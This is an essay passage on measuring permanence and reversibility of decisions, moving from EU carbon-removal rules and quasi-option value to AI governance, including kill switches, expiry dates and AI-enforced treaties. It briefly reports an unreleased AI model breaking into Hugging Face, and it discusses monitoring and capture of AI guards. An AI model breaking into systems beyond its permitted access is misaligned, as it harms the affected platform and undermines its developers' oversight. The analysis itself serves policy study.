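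Carbon markets need a time horizon because buyers want to know what they are paying for. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3012* (2024), a permanent carbon removal stores carbon for several centuries. The full definition, given in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)672*, adds that it must do so "under normal circumstances and using appropriate management practices". Carbon in farmland or wooden buildings can escape more easily, so certificates for it expire when the monitoring period ends. *European carbon storage move good for wood products* (2024), from the paper-industry association PITA, gives a minimum of 35 years for storage in products.

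Regulators cannot observe a storage site for several centuries before certifying it, so they rely on other grounds for confidence. Rules from the European Union (2026) call for captured carbon dioxide to go to permitted geological sites, which are covered by a legal framework of liability for leaks. Biochar, a charcoal-like material, also qualifies, but only the fraction stable enough to hold its carbon for at least several centuries.

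Forecasters of lock-in could put an expiry date on their claims. If the case for an institution's stability rests on fifty years of monitoring its AI systems, the claim could lapse unless the monitoring continues. Holding forecasters liable would be harder, because nobody who predicts a thousand-year regime will be alive to pay if it falls after three hundred years.

The European definition is also incomplete as a forecast. It specifies what should last, for how long and under what conditions, but gives no probability. If "several centuries" means 300 years, a site with a 90 per cent chance of holding its carbon that long can have an annual risk of failure of about one in 2,800, while a site with a 99 per cent chance can have a risk of no more than about one in 30,000. Both sites might seem to fit the definition's wording.

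### What a complete claim includes

A claim of lock-in needs to specify which arrangement is locked in, over what time horizon, with what probability, and who is assumed to be trying to change it. If any of these is missing, a disagreement about the claim can be impossible to settle.

Caplan's examples show why the arrangement needs a careful description. He notes on Econlib that the Soviet Union greatly reduced its internal killing after Stalin died, but the Communist Party kept power until 1991. Counting from the revolution of 1917, Soviet totalitarianism lasted 36 years if it ended with Stalin and 74 if it ended with the party. Any forecast about a future regime would also be affected by the choice of what counts as its end.

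The actors matter for the same reason that a reversal cost needs a named group. A prediction that a dictatorship will survive if nobody opposes it is much weaker than a prediction that it will survive even if most of its subjects oppose it. A world government would have no foreign rivals, so the opponents to consider are its own subjects and officials.

The claim about a 5 per cent risk of "perpetual totalitarianism" could then become:

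*There is a 5 per cent chance that, before the year 3008, one government will rule the whole world and control what its subjects may say, where they may live and what work they do, and that it will then keep this control for at least a thousand calendar years without a break, even if most of its subjects and some of its officials try to end it.*

The probability and both thousand-year periods come from Caplan. The description of totalitarianism and the list of opponents are additions for illustration, and he might choose different ones. But a critic could now say whether she doubts that such a government will emerge, that it will last a thousand years, or that it could survive so much opposition.

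Giving probabilities for more than one horizon is better still. Suppose someone gives a regime a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century. If the hazard is constant, the regime's chance of lasting a thousand years is 35 per cent. If she instead puts that chance at 80 per cent, she must expect the hazard to fall, or think it was probably very low from the start. Giving both figures reveals this assumption, which a single figure for a million years would hide, so she can explain it and other people can challenge her reasons.

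The right horizons depend on the purpose of the claim. Someone deciding whether to oppose a regime may need to know only how likely it is to last the next fifty years. Someone comparing the regime with human extinction needs a horizon close to the expected life of civilisation. In either case, adding a horizon of a few decades takes little effort and gives others a prediction they can check.

### Early signs

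A regime's survival over its first few decades is weak evidence that it will last a thousand years. Suppose one forecaster gives a regime a 1 per cent chance of ending each century and another gives it 50 per cent. The first forecaster would give the regime a 99.5 per cent chance of surviving its first fifty years, and the second would give it 71 per cent. If it survives, someone who initially thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should be only about 58 per cent confident in the first.

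An observer can learn much more from near misses. Suppose both forecasters agree that one serious crisis in ten brings down a regime, and that no regime falls without such a crisis. The first then expects about one crisis in a thousand years, and the second about seven in a century. Fifty years without a crisis would be about thirty times as likely if the first forecaster were right than if the second were, so an undecided observer should become about 97 per cent confident that the first is right. The forecasters would have to agree in advance on what counts as a serious crisis, or the second could say that the regime's troubles were worse than they looked. Counting crises would also miss a danger that comes without warning, such as a hidden flaw that affects every copy of the regime's AI.

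If events speed up, the evidence will arrive sooner. At ten times the historical pace, a regime could face as many tests in five years as regimes used to face in fifty.

The first change of leader is another useful test. According to Caplan, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives after Mao died and began moving the country towards a market economy. Someone who predicts that a regime will keep the same values for a thousand years should expect it to change little at its first succession. If it abandons its founder's main policies within five years of his death, we can already reject the claim. For a regime run by AI, the equivalent test would be the first time a new model replaces its governing systems.

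Anyone who claims that rulers will extend their security step by step should say what the first steps will be. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that early investments in stability could require, for example, central enforcement of international agreements and continuous vetting of essential AI systems. Suppose a government's supporters predicted these two steps. Their claim would look weaker if the government had taken neither after twenty years and more credible if it had taken both, though a government might also take them just to get through the next few decades.

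## How the reversibility of a decision should affect whether to take it

A forecast of how long an arrangement would last is most useful before anyone adopts it, when people can still choose something easier to undo. In the 1970s, economists studying whether to build on wild land worked out the value of choosing the more reversible option. A developer who builds in a valley now can't restore it if it turns out to be precious, so anything people learn later about its value as wilderness comes too late to affect the decision. Waiting a year lets the developer use that information and still build if the valley turns out to matter little.

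The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible commitment. The idea comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper Henry published the same year. Quasi-option value arises only when the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible and people will learn more later. It doesn't depend on risk aversion. Postponing a project can therefore be right even when its expected benefits exceed its costs.

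### A rule that may be good or bad

Suppose a government is considering a rule that, using invented numbers, has a 60 per cent chance of being good, worth 10, and a 40 per cent chance of being bad, worth −20. Suppose also that it will become clear whether the rule is good or bad before a bad rule does any harm.

Suppose a government is considering a rule that has a 60% chance of being good, with a gain of 10, and a 40% chance of being bad, with a loss of 20. If nobody can ever repeal the rule, adopting it has an expected value of 6 − 8, or −2, so the government should not adopt it. If the government can repeal a bad rule at a total loss of 5, adopting the rule has an expected value of 6 − 2, or 4. Adoption breaks even when that loss is 15. If the government can wait to learn whether the rule is good, without losing anything by waiting, it adopts the rule only if it is good, and waiting has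 an expected value of 6.

Waiting usually involves some loss, though. In this table, the loss from keeping the question open is the same whether the rule turns out to be good or bad.

| Cost of delay | Wait for the truth | Adopt now, repeal costs 5 | Never adopt | Adopt now, no repeal possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| 7 | −1 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| 9 | −3 | 4 | 0 | −2 |

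Waiting is best only if delay costs less than 2, the 40 per cent chance of a bad rule multiplied by the cost of repealing it. A government therefore has less reason to wait when repeal costs less.

The example also shows how much more confidence an irreversible step requires. If the government had to choose today between adopting the rule forever and never adopting it, it should adopt the rule if it were more than 67 per cent sure that the rule was good. If it could wait to find out, at a cost of 1, it should adopt the rule forever only if it were at least 95 per cent sure. For a rule that costs 5 to repeal, 80 per cent would be enough.

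### When the option to reverse is worth less than it looks

It is optimistic to assume that people will discover a bad rule before it does harm. If the rule did 10 units of harm before anyone noticed, adopting the repealable version would be worth nothing. Early detection can also take substantial resources. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour by a model, and adds about 20 per cent to the computing required. OpenAI had not been monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because it had underestimated what the model could do. People are most likely to skimp on monitoring when they think a system is safe, so if they are wrong, they may find out late.

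Those in charge also have to be willing to repeal a bad rule. If they would repeal it with probability *r*, adopting the rule is worth −2 + 6*r*, which is positive only if *r* is greater than 1/3. A bad rule may enrich the officials who run it, who may then defend it even though repeal would cost the country very little. A low reversal cost alone therefore does not justify taking a chance on a rule.

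The cost of repeal can rise while people are still learning whether the rule was right. If it started at 5 and grew by 12 per cent a year as careers and budgets came to depend on the rule, it would pass the break-even figure of 15 in the tenth year. A government that expected to know the answer in three years could reasonably go ahead, but one that expected to wait twenty should treat the rule as nearly irreversible from the start.

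Waiting does not always produce information. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. If the only way to find out whether the rule is good is to try it, a government that waits learns nothing, and a small trial may then be best. If the government could try the rule in a tenth of the country, repeal it there for 0.5 if it was bad, and extend it everywhere if it was good, the trial would be worth 5.8, ignoring the delay. That is almost as much as free knowledge. But a trial in a tenth of the world could not properly test a world government, because its main danger is that no rival would be left to resist it.

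### When delay is the greater risk

A rival may act while the government waits. Suppose there is a chance *g* that the rival uses the delay to lock in something worth −20, and that adopting the rule now would prevent this. Waiting is then worth 6 − 26*g*. If *g* is above about 8 per cent, adopting the repealable rule now is better than waiting. Above about 31 per cent, even the permanent rule, worth −2, is better than waiting.

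A repealable rule might not stop the rival, however. If anyone can repeal it at a cost of only 5, so can the rival. This is a real argument for making some arrangements hard to undo.

Every side can argue that it must impose its own permanent rule before a dangerous rival does. Suppose two coalitions each see a 35 per cent chance that the other will lock in something terrible. Each would then have reason to impose its own permanent rule, even though it expected that rule to do more harm than good. If they could trust each other to wait, each would have an expected value of 6 instead. Anyone who makes this argument should therefore have evidence about the rival's intentions and abilities, and should first have tried to agree on a delay.

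Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes getting such a delay by giving a coalition of mostly democratic countries a temporary monopoly on developing AGI. With no competitor close behind, the coalition could slow down at dangerous moments, and the paper suggests that pauses of only a few months would be very valuable. But the monopoly would itself concentrate a great deal of power in the coalition, and its members might not want to give that power up.

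### Stable against everything except the right causes

Making every arrangement easy to reverse would also make good ones easy to destroy. In the example, ignoring the cost of repeal, removing a bad rule gains 20 and removing a good one loses 10, so easy repeal is worth having only if more than a third of repeals remove bad rules. That seems likely for a tax or a technical standard but not for a ban on torture, because people are more likely to want to lift such a ban when they are frightened or angry than when they have discovered that torture is acceptable.

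Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a similar case in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, where they suggest that it might be good to make some basic human rights last for a very long time, and that some stability may be needed to stop anyone from ever locking in bad values. Many groups would also agree that some disasters must not happen even once, such as the use of a weapon that could end civilisation. If a ban on such a weapon failed, it would be too late to correct it afterwards.

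They suggest an institution that is stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. It would be easy to change by these routes and extremely difficult to change by any other, including invasion, bribery, hacking and hardware failure. This is better than making every change equally difficult, because it can keep out the rival without shutting out citizens who have changed their minds.

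If a decision can be reversed by vote, someone still has to decide how votes are allocated. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) points out that, after AGI, a country might multiply its population very quickly with digital citizens, or with artificial wombs and robots to raise the children. Under one person, one vote, the fastest-growing country could then take control. Fixing each country's share of the votes would prevent this, but the shares could eventually become very disproportionate to population. A procedure for changing decisions that works well in one century may therefore be captured or become unjust in another, so the institution would also need a way to revise the procedure.

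Using loyal AI guards to protect an open constitution is also dangerous. Finnveden and his colleagues acknowledge that protecting an institution in this way might require some of the same procedures as locking in particular values. A group that gained control of the guards would only have to remove the voting clause to lock in its own values. The open design is still better, but its builders should weigh the chance of capture against its benefits. That chance may be considerable if a few engineers can rewrite the guards' instructions.

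### Reversibility in current AI rules

Before the European Commission adds a new use of AI to the high-risk list, Article 7 of the EU's AI Act requires it to consider how easily people could correct or reverse what the AI system does, given the available technical remedies. The Commission may not treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not change this article.

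This reversal-cost test doesn't specify whose cost matters. A bank that wrongly refused a loan could reverse its decision in a minute, but the applicant might need a lawyer and six months to make it do so. The test also covers only one outcome at a time. A welfare office might be able to correct any single decision its software makes, yet be unable to function without the software because it has dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work. Measuring permanence as a threshold would show this danger, because the office would still depend on the software after its reasons for buying it had gone.

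OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for deciding which dangerous abilities the company tracks most closely in its models. One is that the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it immediately or that it is "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". A cyberattack that cost hundreds of billions of dollars in a day could therefore meet this criterion even if engineers repaired everything within a year.

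The word "feasible" again suggests reversal cost, but the framework does not specify who must be able to carry out the remedy or how long it may take. A harm that builds up slowly is harder to classify, because feasible remedies may exist in its early years but go unused, and the harm may already have happened by the time none are left. The harm must also be severe, which the framework defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If a group used AI to take permanent control of a country without bloodshed or economic loss, that would not qualify. The framework tracks AI self-improvement, partly because it could threaten human control of AI, but its definition of harm does not include lasting influence as such.

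OpenAI's framework has a stronger rule for biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement at the level it calls Critical, where the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Waiting makes sense when the next step could be irreversible. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, its *Path to Astra* still used the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and the company judged that its model Astra had met it.

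Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour that the company wants its AI model Claude to have, and is the final authority on that subject. Anthropic can replace the text, as it did when it announced a new constitution in January 2026. But the text affects Claude through training, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match it. Reversing a bad passage therefore also requires training a model on the new wording and checking that the old behaviour has gone, which is likely to be most of the work. The difficulty of reversal also differs greatly between groups, because a user who objects to a passage can't revise it.

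In Forethought's proposal for an international project, by contrast, the member governments would set the limits of such a document by a two-thirds vote. Those limits should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. It would then be harder to change the AI's values than it is for a company today, but also harder for a single government to use the AI for its own ends.

### Expiry dates and reviews

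If an institution's founders know they will understand its task better later, they can give it an end date. *AGI and World Government* applies this to the first project to build AGI. The project's governing board would by default control how the AGI behaved. If AI then improved very rapidly, the project might become powerful enough to disarm every other country without bloodshed, and so become a world government without anyone having planned it. The paper therefore favours an explicitly interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. As with option value, the reason to wait is that people would design a better government after more thought and with the help of advanced AI.

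Forethought's draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI" starts with interim terms and calls for definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. The precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network, whose members also began with interim terms. If necessary, a committee of experts would decide when AGI had arrived. The 2045 date is a sensible precaution because without it, a member that liked the interim terms could keep disputing whether the five years had begun.

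But the draft has no rule for what happens if the members miss the deadline, and the deadline's effect depends almost entirely on that. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, and amendments need two-thirds. If the interim terms continued until two-thirds agreed on a replacement, the United States could keep them indefinitely by rejecting every proposal. If the project instead had to close on the same date unless two-thirds voted to renew it, the other members could end it against American wishes.

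Even the two-thirds rule might not stop the United States from amending the treaty alone. Members and companies would buy 23 per cent of the shares in stages, and if unsold shares carried no votes, the United States would start with 52 votes out of 77, just over two-thirds. Elsewhere, the proposal also requires two-thirds of the nine founding members to agree to major decisions, which would prevent the United States from acting alone, but the draft treaty omits that condition. Forethought describes the draft as work in progress and expects its details to be wrong, but details like this would decide whether a review could change anything.

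The effect of reviewing an institution depends on who decides whether it continues. Suppose an institution without reviews has a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, and therefore a 61 per cent chance of lasting fifty years. Now add a review every ten years. If an independent assembly decides, and has a 20 per cent chance of ending the institution each time, the chance of lasting fifty years falls to 20 per cent. If the institution's own leaders decide, and have a 1 per cent chance of ending it each time, the chance falls only to 58 per cent. Reviews by the leaders hardly affect the hazard rate, and they may make the institution look more accountable than it is.

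A fixed date can lower the reversal cost even when it doesn't force a change. Opponents of an arrangement often have trouble finding one another and agreeing when to act, and a scheduled review partly solves that problem. Governments that would be afraid to demand a renegotiation alone can prepare for one that everybody already expects. This helps only if they still have some power when the date arrives. Five years after AGI, the leading country might have an unbeatable army, which would make the arrangement prohibitively difficult to end even though ending it would be legally easy.

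Forethought's proposal would use physical controls to prevent this. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the AI models and divide them among the founders, so that using them required the consent of two-thirds. With nine founders, any four could block their use. These controls would do more than the expiry date to keep reversal easy, provided that no member could secretly make a working copy of a model. A country with such a copy could ignore both the switches and the date.

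Reviews matter more when the founders have had little time to think. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal for the United States to pause frontier AI development for one month once AI crosses certain thresholds, and to convene other countries to draft treaties during the pause. Waiting a month has value in the sense Arrow and Fisher described, but treaties written in a month would probably contain serious mistakes, so they should have much shorter terms than treaties governments had debated for years. If AI made events move a hundred times faster, even a five-year term would cover five hundred years' worth of change at the normal pace.

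Legislators can usually move the dates they set. About two years after the EU adopted the AI Act, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems. The postponement shows that lawmakers could easily change their own law, which is useful when a rule is premature. But an expiry date would give no protection if those who benefit from delaying it could postpone it as easily.

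Advanced AI might make an expiry date harder to evade. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that parties who disagree about values could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise, and give those systems the military means to do it. The compromise could include an end date, so that the systems would stop obeying the interim government when its term ran out, even if its ruler refused to leave. But then nobody could extend the term in an emergency, and the enforcing systems would have to be permanent enough to outlast the interim government.
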